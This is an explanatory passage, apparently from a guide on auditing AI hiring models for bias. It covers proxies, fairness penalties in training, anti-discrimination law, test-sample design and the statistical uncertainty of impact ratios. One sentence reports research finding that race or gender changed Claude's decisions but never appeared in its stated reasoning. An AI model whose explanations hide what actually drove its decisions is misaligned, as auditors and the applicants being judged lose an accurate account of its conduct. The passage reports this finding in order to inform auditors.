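A name swap changes only the name, not anything else that might differ between groups. Suppose a model ignores names but deducts 5 points for a career break of more than a year, and 30% of women and 10% of men have had one. Swapping names doesn't change any scores, but the deduction lowers women's scores by an average of 1.5 points and men's by 0.5.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested subtler clues on résumés without names. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with different ethnic groups and genders. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone. Its accuracy for gender, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 with only the languages and rose to 0.77 when activities were added, then to 0.86 with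 volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. The researchers also had 18 models compare each version with the original résumé. The gap in win rates between the most and least successful groups averaged about 7 percentage points. Versions suggesting Chinese men usually did best, and those suggesting Indian or Malay candidates tended to do worst.

Deleting the languages would not solve the problem, because models can also infer a candidate's ethnic or cultural group from other parts of a résumé. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave 620 résumés the same language entry and varied only the description of community work, activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended group 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were most obvious, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest.

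Yet this had almost no effect on scores, which differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between the minority and Anglo versions. When the researchers made models choose between two résumés, the models mostly picked whichever came first, and one comparison produced an apparent impact ratio of 0.39. The disparity disappeared when the researchers allowed ties. Tan and colleagues had allowed ties and tested both orders, so this flaw does not explain their results. But they deliberately chose stereotyped clues, which may be less common in real résumés.

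A college can also serve as a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group to résumés without names. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges differ in other ways, such as prestige, but this preference shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was part of the reason.

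Writing style is another clue to an applicant's race or gender, although applicants can now disguise it with language models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises research which found that models make racist decisions from dialect alone. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and found that the choice of signal can change an audit's conclusion. Human recruiters may respond to style too. According to *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, women whose cover letters used less feminine language were less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields.

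### Should a useful proxy stay?

An employer might object that removing every proxy would leave nothing to select on. Even the hospital's practical test is a proxy for sex. In the earlier example, men's and women's average scores differ by half a standard deviation, so guessing an applicant's sex from the score alone would be right about 60% of the time. Dropping the test would discard good evidence of skill, which would hurt skilled women as well as skilled men.

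Removing only the obvious proxies might not close the gap between groups. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) used census data to simulate a selection decision, with high income as the favourable result. The method identified and corrected decisions that depended on sex, race or age. The corrections raised the impact ratio substantially but not to legal parity, because supposedly neutral predictors such as education and working hours carried information about group membership. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that removing predictors during fitting even widened the gap in some of their data.

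A link with group membership does not rule a predictor out, but the employer should have to show that the predictor is relevant enough to justify keeping it. American law takes a similar approach. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* explains that an employer can defend a selection procedure with adverse impact by showing that it is relevant to the job and a business necessity. The hospital could keep a sound practical test by this standard, but not height, and it would need evidence that people do worse work after a career break before counting the break against them.

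A predictor can be only partly relevant to a job. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that membership of a robotics club might indicate technical interest as well as gender. They doubt that this explains their results, partly because the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In a separate test of four models, the Chinese-language version also won most often when the versions differed only in language, although no job required a language. An employer could measure technical skill with a work sample and ignore club membership.

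A predictor can correlate with performance ratings without being relevant to the job. Suppose the hospital employs equal numbers of men and women, and half the women but only 5% of the men play netball. Women's ratings average 3.2 and men's 3.5, whether or not they play. Players then average 3.23 and everyone else 3.40, so a model trained without data on sex will mark applicants down for playing netball. Comparing players with non-players of the same sex reveals the mistake, because their average ratings are equal.

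That comparison still depends on fair ratings. If supervisors mark down technicians with foreign accents, accent will predict ratings among both women and men. The hospital would need a job analysis to find out whether an accent affects the work.

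## Group membership and the model's training objective

An employer that wants to avoid discrimination usually begins by withholding applicants' sex and race from the model. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, meaning that the model does not use group membership when it scores people. An auditor can check this by reading the list of predictors and confirming that every applicant is scored with the same formula. In the mock labour markets of *Inclusive AI in hiring* (Ip, 2025), participants thought gender-blind algorithms were the fairest, but algorithms that gave men and women an equal chance of success attracted the most female applicants to a competitive job.

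### What a blind model can still learn

The model learns to use anything that helps predict the outcome label, including clues to a person's sex. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, imagine a workplace where managers give men lower ratings. A model trained on those ratings could give an applicant a higher score for using the phrase "my husband", because most people who use it are women.

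The size of this effect is easy to work out for a linear model fitted to a large sample by least squares. Suppose supervisors mark every woman down by the same amount. Then

share of the deduction that reaches the scores = share of the variation in sex that the predictors explain

When there are equal numbers of men and women, the hospital's practical test explains only about 6% of the variation in sex. If supervisors deduct 0.3 from women's ratings, a model that uses the test alone widens the gap in scores by about 0.02. The 25 weak clues from the earlier example together let an auditor guess someone's sex correctly 85% of the time. They explain about 51% of the variation, so a model that used them would widen the gap by about 0.15. Unawareness therefore offers reasonable protection when a model has two or three predictors, but much less when it has thousands.

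Using group membership can sometimes make a model more accurate for members of that group. Suppose confusing instructions lower the test scores of late learners of English by 4 points. A model that adds 0.03 to the predicted rating for each test point would then under-predict their ratings by 0.12. A model that also used late-learner status would add the 0.12 back. But if supervisors also marked these technicians down by 0.3, the model would subtract 0.18 to match the ratings. According to *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, using group membership or fitting a separate model for each group can improve accuracy and reduce adverse impact. Both methods are probably illegal for selecting staff, according to the review, but could be useful for other purposes, such as retaining employees.

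### Why the counterfactual test is hard to carry out

Counterfactual fairness is a stricter standard. It requires that an applicant's score would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. Some auditors test for this by changing only the applicant's recorded sex and checking whether the score changes. A blind model always passes this test because it doesn't use sex as an input.

A proper fairness test also changes everything that sex influenced, so it needs a causal diagram showing what sex affects and how those things affect the score. Suppose a woman with 70 points on the exam and four years' experience gets 3.5 from the hospital's model, and two auditors hold different views of the causes, both consistent with the hospital's records. The first believes that local schools steer girls away from a laboratory course worth 5 points on the exam. If so, she would have had 75 points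 and a score of 3.65 as a man, and the model fails. The second thinks men do better only because the hospital recruits them from a college that teaches the course. In that case, being a man would not have changed her education, and the model passes.

The difficulty grows with the number of predictors. Men and women may use language differently in countless ways that vary between cultures, so nobody could draw a complete diagram for an interview transcript.

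A related idea, fair inference, is to judge whether each causal path is legitimate. The practical test could stay even if sex had influenced applicants' schooling, provided the test measures a skill needed for the job. Credit scores are harder to defend in hiring because past discrimination has affected them and their relevance to job performance is unclear. In the practical version the review describes, the developer starts with predictors that have a well-established link to performance, whatever gaps they produce, and adds others only if they do not increase adverse impact.

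### Putting the gap into the objective

A developer who tells the software only to minimise prediction error gives it a reason to reproduce any gap in the labels. The alternative is to put the gap into the quantity that the software minimises, which is called the loss. Rottman and colleagues used this version:

loss = Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + α Σ (coefficient)² + β Σ (group's average prediction − overall average prediction)²

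The first sum runs over people, the second over predictors and the third over groups. The α term discourages large coefficients, which often reflect accidental patterns in the training sample. The β term penalises gaps between groups, and setting β = 0 removes this penalty.

Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of men and women and is choosing between two models. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore α and use the average squared error.

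| | Average squared error | Gap between men and women | Penalty before weighting | Loss with β = 0 | Loss with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.50 | 0.3 | 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| Model Q | 0.52 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 | 0.520 | 0.525 |

The software selects P when β is below 0.5 and Q when it is above. An auditor should find out who chose β and why.

The developer can draw a trade-off curve by fitting the model at many values of β and plotting accuracy against the gap. The best points form the Pareto frontier. No available model has a smaller gap than a model on the frontier without also being less accurate. A model off the frontier is a poor choice because another is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

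The developer needs group membership to calculate the penalty during training, but the finished model scores applicants without it. The penalty shifts weight away from predictors that favour the higher-scoring group. It equalises only the groups' average scores, so selection rates can still differ if one group's scores vary more. Developers can penalise other differences between groups, such as differences in accuracy, or consider group gaps when choosing a model's technical settings. The review cites research in which removing group gaps from the training labels and then penalising gaps during training worked better than either step alone.

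Small samples limit all of this. According to the review, a traditional selection system needs at least about 300 people for a single comparison between two groups, and more for several comparisons. The hospital's 600 training cases might be enough to compare men and women, but not for comparisons involving a minority group with 30 members.

### Removing predictors or penalising gaps

Rottman and colleagues compared the penalty with the more familiar practice of deleting predictors. They had video interviews from 32,989 people who applied to teach at one American organisation, and performance ratings for the 13,518 who were hired. Software transcribed the answers and turned them into 16,285 predictors. Most recorded whether an applicant used a particular word, and 768 were numbers from a language model.

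For the deletion method, the researchers ranked predictors by how much they added to group gaps relative to their effect on the scores. They dropped the worst 100, refitted the model and repeated this 40 times. For the penalty method, they kept every predictor and raised β. Both methods targeted gaps by race, age and sex at the same time. The table shows results for people whose data the researchers did not use to fit the models.

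| Model | Correlation with performance | Black–white gap in scores (d) | Over-prediction for Black teachers (d_Mod) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.556 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 predictors removed | 0.509 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 4,000 predictors removed | 0.418 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.521 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 0.501 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Penalty, β = 10 | 0.488 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

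The original model had a larger gap than the ratings it learned from, where d was 0.44. Both methods could almost eliminate the gap, but the penalty reduced accuracy less. At a gap of 0.07, the correlation was 0.488 with the penalty and 0.418 after deletion. The penalty can reduce a predictor's weight slightly and adjust the others to compensate, whereas deletion removes the predictor entirely. In this model, the size of a predictor's coefficient also cancels out of the deletion method's ranking ratio, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A very useful predictor was therefore as likely to be deleted as a nearly useless one with the same group gap.

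If an employer selects 30% of the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio reaches 0.80 when d falls to 0.18, which would take a β between 1 and 3.

If the ratings are right, the last column shows how much the model over-predicts Black teachers' performance. As the score gap approaches zero, the over-prediction grows to almost the whole 0.44 gap in the ratings. Rottman and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on why the ratings differ, which can't be determined from their data.

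All five researchers worked for HireVue, a company that sells video interviews. Its software estimated each applicant's race, sex and age from names and video stills, with a reported accuracy of 87% for ethnicity. The mistakes probably made the initial gaps look smaller. The performance measure was a single question about perceived teaching quality, available only for hired applicants, but the penalty also included applicants without ratings, because calculating a score gap requires only their predictors and group. An auditor can trust the comparison between the two methods more than the exact figures, which would differ for another job.

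### Where the law draws the line

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment in American employment, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores by race, sex or other protected characteristics. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* concludes from these laws that, in practice, a developer may use group data to design a model, but group membership may not affect how the finished model scores an individual.

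| Use of group data | Probably legal in hiring, on the review's reading? |
|---|---|
| Rebalancing the training sample | Yes |
| Penalising group gaps during training | Yes |
| Comparing finished models before choosing one | Yes |
| Using race or sex as a predictor | No |
| Fitting a separate model for each group | No |
| Rescaling predictors separately for each group | No |

The last method is easy to miss because it looks technical. If men average 66 points on the practical test and women 62, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group, rescaling within each group gives a man with 66 points a value of 0 and a woman with 66 points a value of 0.5. The two applicants performed equally well but received different rescaled scores because of their sex.

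In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. According to the review, employers should therefore reduce gaps before they use a model rather than after they see who has passed.

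Not all lawyers agree with this line. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, has argued that using separate models for different groups could be legal in the United States, a view the review strongly rejects. Support for the permitted uses is also weaker than the table may suggest. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) encouraged developers to make adjustments that reduce adverse impact, and several scholars agreed, but the review found no court decision on such adjustments.

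European law is similar. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination, and EU and national laws distinguish direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. An employer can justify a neutral criterion that disadvantages a group by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. According to the review, separate models or group-specific scoring are likely to be illegal for hiring in Europe too.

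### Looking for a less discriminatory model

A blind model can still be illegal because of its effects. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, set out the three steps of an American disparate impact case:

1. The claimant shows that a practice has unequal effects on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a business necessity.
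3. The claimant shows that the employer could, without undue hardship, have used a less discriminatory alternative that served the same purpose.

The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines of 1978 likewise favour the procedure with smaller group differences when two are equally valid. In a plausible example from the teaching data, setting β to 0.3 reduced the Black–white gap by a third while lowering the correlation by only 0.013, a change that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. An employer using the original model would struggle to argue that no comparable alternative existed. The Upstart case was harder because the alternative with the smaller gap was also less accurate, and the parties would have had to argue about how much accuracy matters.

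A rejected applicant cannot easily repeat such a search. The employer or its vendor may refuse to share the model and training data as trade secrets, and training a comparable large model is expensive. Cen and colleagues propose a way for claimants to show that an alternative exists without building it. They derive a formula for an upper limit on the lowest prediction error achievable at each size of group gap (the Pareto frontier). The claimant trains as few as seven small models, uses them to estimate the formula's unknown values and extrapolates to a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model has a much higher error than this limit at the same gap, better models should exist. The claimant still needs test data, a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data the developer used.

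The formula applies to one measure of error and one measure of fairness, the gap in selection rates. The researchers tested it only on artificial data, where it held even when some of its assumptions were violated. A court would also have to accept an extrapolated curve as evidence.

A developer has much better access and can search directly for models with less adverse impact, but it may be reluctant to record what it finds. The review warns that an employer could expose itself to liability by considering such a model and rejecting it. An auditor should therefore be suspicious if a vendor says it compared no alternatives.

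### American enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, although the law that allows them remains in force. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes disparate treatment, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains.

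On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The opinion says an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. It says claimants must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and offer an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. If courts adopted this view, employers could easily meet step 2, and most cases would be decided at step 3. A curve showing that some better model exists might not count as offering an alternative.

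Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a reply from former agency leaders, who object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that the Supreme Court has long treated the two prohibitions as compatible. The opinion may weaken the case for using group data in design, because a penalty on racial gaps requires the developer to consider race. An opponent could use the department's reasoning against such a penalty even though the finished model is blind to race.

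According to the law firm NT Lakis, the EEOC is moving to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, and the federal personnel office has already removed references to them from its own rules, effective 31 July. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that withdrawal would remove the accepted method for defending a selection procedure but not the liability, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. Private claimants and state agencies can still sue. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, an employer could not calculate an impact ratio for a court or for its own use.

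### What explanations can show an auditor

Explanations of a model can be global or local. Global explanations describe the model as a whole, including its training data, accuracy and most important predictors. Local explanations describe one person's score, for example by listing the predictors that raised or lowered it or by finding a similar applicant who scored higher.

For a linear model, an auditor can split a group gap exactly:

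a predictor's contribution to the gap = its coefficient × the difference between the groups' averages

If men applying to the hospital average 4 more points on the test and one more year of experience than women, the test contributes 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 to the gap and experience contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. The auditor can use these contributions to decide which predictors to examine first. An explanation can also reveal a forbidden input or an absurd one, such as "my husband".

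It cannot show whether the 0.12 reflects skill, poor schooling or confusing instructions, or whether the ratings were fair. A predictor with a low rank can still do harm. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same predictor. Coefficients of 0.3 and 0 give the same scores as coefficients of 0.15 and 0.15, but they rank the predictors differently. Real proxies overlap similarly, so the influence of sex may be spread over hundreds of predictors that each look trivial.

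A complex model is usually explained through a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate its scores, so the explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree. A language model's written reasons for a decision are no more dependable. Karvonen and Marks found that race or gender changed Claude's answer but never appeared in its reasoning.

*Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* recommends accepting a less interpretable model only if it is sufficiently more accurate. In the teaching study, the predictions of a model that used only words had a correlation of 0.547 with performance. Adding the language model's 768 numbers, which an auditor could not interpret, raised the correlation to 0.556. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge that even with their penalty method, it is hard to tell why the weights changed as they did. The employer would have to decide whether a gain of 0.009 justified using predictors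 that nobody could check for relevance to teaching.

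## Who is in the test sample and when it was collected

A correlation or an impact ratio describes how a model performed on particular people at a particular time. The hospital's developer set aside 300 of its 1,000 technicians for testing. The hospital had already hired these technicians, and the same supervisors had rated them over the same years as the training sample. But the hospital needs to know how the model will treat people who apply next year.

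### Four ways to test

In a single random split, software shuffles the records and sets some aside for testing. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* calls this the least rigorous design because it is prone to sampling error, meaning a different shuffle would give a different result. If a minority makes up 5% of the hospital's file, the 300 test cases should include about 15 of its members, but one shuffle might select 10 and another 20.

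In k-fold cross-validation, each person is in the test sample once. With ten folds, the developer divides the 1,000 technicians into ten groups of 100, fits the model to nine groups and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until every group has been tested. The hospital can then use all 50 of its minority technicians when it compares groups. The ten models differ slightly from one another and from the final model, so the result applies to the developer's method of building models rather than to the final model itself.

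A separate concurrent sample dates from about the same time as the training data but comes from another source, such as technicians at a neighbouring hospital. A lagged test sample comes from a later period.

| Test | What usually stays as it was in training | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Single random split | Employer, period, raters, kind of people | Reliance on accidental patterns |
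| k-fold cross-validation | Employer, period, raters, kind of people | The same, with less dependence on one shuffle |
| Separate concurrent sample | Period, and often the kind of people | Reliance on one employer's habits |
| Lagged sample | Employer, and often the kind of people | Effects of change over time |

The review ranks the lagged sample as the most rigorous because it matches how an employer uses a model, fitting it to past records and applying it to later ones. Suppose the hospital began recruiting from a new college in 2025. A random split puts some of that college's graduates in both the training and test samples, so the model has learned from them before the test. A model fitted only to earlier records scores graduates of that college for the first time in the test, as it would have done in real use.

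This ranking is about design, and a good design can't make up for a tiny sample. A lagged sample of 40 people may be less informative than a random split of 300. A sample collected in 2026 also can't show the effect of something that changes in 2027.

### Later employees are still not applicants

If the hospital waits a year and then tests the model on its current technicians, the sample is lagged, but everyone in it has already passed a selection process. According to the review, testing on employees can give a wrong estimate of how a model meant for applicants will perform, including the size of its group differences.

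Testing on current employees instead of applicants can cause a large error. Male applicants average 66 points on the practical test and female applicants 62, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group. If the hospital has only ever hired people with at least 65 points, the men it employs average 71.8 and the women 70.4. The gap is 1.4 points among employees, compared with 4 among applicants, and d is about 0.3 instead of 0.5. If the hospital proposes a cut-off of 65, every current technician passes and the impact ratio is 1.00. Among applicants, 55% of men and 35% of women would pass, a ratio of 0.64.

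A later sample can also contain the same people as the training sample. A model may then identify a patient from the training data instead of predicting the illness. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, studied records that follow the same patients, loans or machines over time. Hendel measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. In a sepsis forecasting task, filling gaps in the records with each patient's last measurement seemed to raise AUC by 0.163 when both samples included hours of data from the same patients, but raised it by only 0.046 when the test used new patients.

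Splitting the records by date did not solve this problem in mortgage data, where 75% of the loans had records on both sides of the cut-off date. Including the tested loans' own earlier records in training raised AUC by 0.043, compared with training on the same number of records from other loans. In the sepsis model, the inflation disappeared on average when Hendel trained only on patients' earlier hours.

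In hiring, the same risk arises if people apply more than once, or if a developer treats each interview answer as a separate record. A developer can avoid it by keeping all of a person's records on the same side of the train-test split.

### The older argument about testing employees

Psychologists debated whether to validate hiring tests on employees or applicants long before anyone used machine learning to hire. In concurrent validation, an employer tests its current staff and compares their scores with their current performance. In predictive validation, it tests applicants, hires without looking at the scores, and compares the scores of those hired with their later performance. In a common variant, the employer uses the scores in hiring, so it has no performance data for most low scorers.

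Critics of the concurrent design raised the same objections that apply to training a model on incumbents, such as the narrower range of scores and the effects of experience. Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984), in *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982*, compared the designs using 99 articles from two journals:

| Design | Number of correlations | Average correlation with the outcome |
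|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 153 | 0.34 |
| Predictive, scores not used in hiring | 99 | 0.30 |
| Predictive, scores used in hiring | 114 | 0.26 |

The cheaper concurrent studies did not give lower correlations, although many psychologists had expected them to. Schmitt and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Barrett, Phillips and Alexander, which found that the differences between employees and applicants had little effect on the size of the correlations.

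These averages are a rough guide because the designs were used with different tests, jobs and outcomes. Larger samples also count for more, and one sample of 68,616 people supplies three-quarters of the weight in the second row. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?*, published on an assessment vendor's website, compares the designs more directly, using the same assessment and outcome at two financial institutions. The correlations for existing consumers and applicants did not differ significantly, although applicants showed signs of presenting themselves favourably.

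Neither comparison includes results by group. An employer might reasonably use current staff for a first estimate of how well a test predicts performance overall, but the example with the cut-off of 65 shows why it shouldn't use them to estimate an impact ratio.

### Random and time-ordered tests compared

Researchers in other fields have measured how much a random split inflates a model's test results. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, used about 40 million online advertising records from ten days to predict whether people would click. Liu trained three models on five days of records and tested them on later days, then moved the training period forward by one day and repeated the test. For comparison, Liu trained and tested the models on a random split of all ten days.

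On the first day after the first training period, the random split overstated AUC by about 0.014 for all three models. After the second training period, the difference on the nearest day was less than 0.001. The first gap may be partly because the random-split models had 20% more training data, compared with only 1% more in the second comparison. Across the four days after the first training period, the difference ranged from −0.004 to +0.016, so on some days the random split made the models look worse.

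The random split was more consistently misleading about calibration. In the main run, it gave a smaller calibration error than the time-ordered test in 22 of 24 comparisons. An employer that reads a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of success therefore has reason to be wary of a calibration figure from a random split.

Comparing models on a random split of data from one period can also lead a developer to choose the one that will deteriorate fastest. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of model on photographs, product reviews and scientific abstracts, then tested them on earlier and later periods. The models that were most accurate within the training period tended to deteriorate fastest, because they relied on details that changed over time.

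Only Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, measured group gaps with both a chronological and a random split. They predicted crime rates in the electoral wards of Bristol, England. They first trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested on data from 2022, then repeated the test with data from all the years split at random. To measure fairness, they compared the average prediction error, in crimes per 1,000 people, between wards with high and low shares of a given ethnic or religious group.

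The random split gave smaller gaps than the time-ordered split in some cases and larger gaps in others. For wards with many and few Chinese residents, the gap was 10.7 in the random test and 14.5 in the time-ordered test for one type of model, but 13.3 and 11.5 for another. The choice of split made more difference to whether attempts to reduce the gap appeared to work. Bo and colleagues tried four methods and counted a result as effective if it cut the gap by more than 25%. They found six effective results with the random split and three with the time-ordered one. With one neural network, oversampling reduced the gap from 13.5 to 9.4 in the random test but raised it slightly, from 13.2 to 13.8, in the time-ordered test.

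If the same happened in hiring, a vendor could show a convincing reduction in adverse impact that did not appear among later applicants. But the Bristol result may not apply to hiring, because the study examined wards rather than people, covered only one city, and used training years that included the COVID-19 lockdowns.

None of these comparisons used data on job applicants. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles Be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) counts nearly 20 studies of machine learning in hiring published in leading journals since 2016, and lists changing data among the problems that may reduce a model's validity over time. The case for lagged testing in hiring is based mainly on the logic of the design and on evidence from advertising, crime statistics and similar data.

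### How far chance can move a ratio

Suppose a test sample contains 100 men and 100 women, and the model selects 20 of the men and 15 of the women. In a second test it selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.75 both times. To see whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor divides it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, p is the overall selection rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. By convention, a z above 1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction less than 5% of the time.

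| | 100 in each group | 1,000 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | 0.93 | 2.94 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal | 35% | 0.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.41 to 1.38 | 0.62 to 0.91 |

The smaller test is compatible with both severe adverse impact against women and a clear advantage for them, so a vendor that reports "no statistically significant adverse impact" from such a test has shown very little. If the true selection rates were 20% and 15%, a test with 100 people in each group would produce a significant result only about 15% of the time. The hospital would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even with the larger test in the table, the true ratio could be above or below 0.80.

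Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from standard data sets and found that fairness measures varied widely between samples, even when the model stayed the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports a similar test using 20 random splits of the COMPAS data and of another standard data set. For one small group, a simple comparison of selection rates flagged unfairness in roughly half the splits, while a method based on confidence intervals gave the same result in every split.

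A consistent answer of "no violation detected" can still be wrong, because a small sample may never provide enough evidence to detect one. The auditor should report the interval along with the verdict. An employer that sees an interval of 0.41 to 1.38 can tell that it needs more data.

### Small groups and missing information

Some measures use only part of a group, which leaves even fewer cases. The hospital's 300 test cases include about 15 people from the minority. If eight of them are good workers and the model selects six of those eight, the true positive rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 97%. An auditor who also wanted to examine minority women separately might have four good workers to study.

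A model can treat minority women badly even when its results for women and for the minority as a whole look acceptable, so the auditor can't leave out intersectional groups. But testing many small groups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor makes ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no true differences exist, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. It is better to choose the most important comparisons beforehand and treat unexpected gaps as reasons to collect more data.

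Often the auditor does not know who belongs to which group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 bias audits that employers and vendors had published under New York City's law. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing. The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate of any one group must lie between these limits:

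selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

The lower limit is based on the assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the model rejected every one of them. In that case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.80. If the unknown applicants instead have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%. Both percentages show what is possible given the missing data and are not estimates of how many tools have adverse impact.

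A fairness test can leave out many applicants because their gender is unknown. The *Responsible AI* page of Eightfold, a recruitment software company, reports scoring rates of 75.4% for 1,250 men and 74.7% for 395 women, a ratio of 0.99, close to parity. The calculation excludes 1,235 applicants of unknown gender. If women made up the same share of these applicants as of the others, about 297 of them were women. Depending on how those women scored, and with the men's rate unchanged, the true ratio could be from 0.57 to 1.13. The extremes are unlikely, but people who decline to state their gender may differ from those who do.

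Eightfold had too little real data on race, so it used interviews in which a language model played the candidates, with names chosen to suggest each group. This is a form of name swap, so it cannot show how real applicants from different groups would answer. The New York law allows artificial test data when historical data are insufficient. Gerchick and colleagues found such data in 16% of the 44 reports that contained the audits. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, a method that does not test the tool.

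### Fairness gains that shrink

When a developer searches for a model with a small group gap, some of the patterns the search finds will exist only by chance. Suppose minority members of the training sample happened to do unusually well on a test of attention. The search will give that test extra weight, which might raise the impact ratio to 0.85 in the training sample. If the advantage was accidental, the ratio might be only 0.75 among new applicants.

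Song, Wee and Newman (2017), in *Diversity Shrinkage*, used simulations to study this loss in hiring. They chose weights for several tests to give the best trade-offs between expected job performance and diversity, then applied those weights to new simulated applicants. The loss of diversity was sizeable in samples of 500 or fewer when they combined cognitive tests with other measures, such as personality tests, but typically negligible in samples of at least 100 when they used only cognitive subtests. The loss was greater when the original result showed a large improvement.

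With at least 100 people, the chosen weights still usually did better on new applicants than weighting every test equally. An employer can expect some of the predicted gain to disappear, but searching for the best weights can still be worthwhile. The simulations can't show how much of the gain would disappear for a model with thousands of predictors.

A fresh random sample can reveal this loss because accidental patterns rarely recur in new people. Detecting any further loss from changes in the applicants or the job requires a lagged sample. The developer must not use either sample until the search is over.

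### When pooled jobs hide a problem

An easy way to get a larger sample is to combine jobs or employers, but opposite effects can then cancel out:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory technician | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.50, against women |
| Receptionist | 15 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50, against men |
| Both jobs pooled | 45 of 200 | 45 of 200 | 1.00 |

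Pooling jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the hospital selects 50% of applicants for one job and 10% for another, with equal rates for men and women in each. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 80 women for the second, the hospital selects 42 of the 100 men and 18 of the 100 women. The pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.43, although the ratio within each job is 1.

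New York's law lets auditors pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. They do not show that opposite effects cancelled out in any audit, but a reader could not tell from reports like these whether they had.

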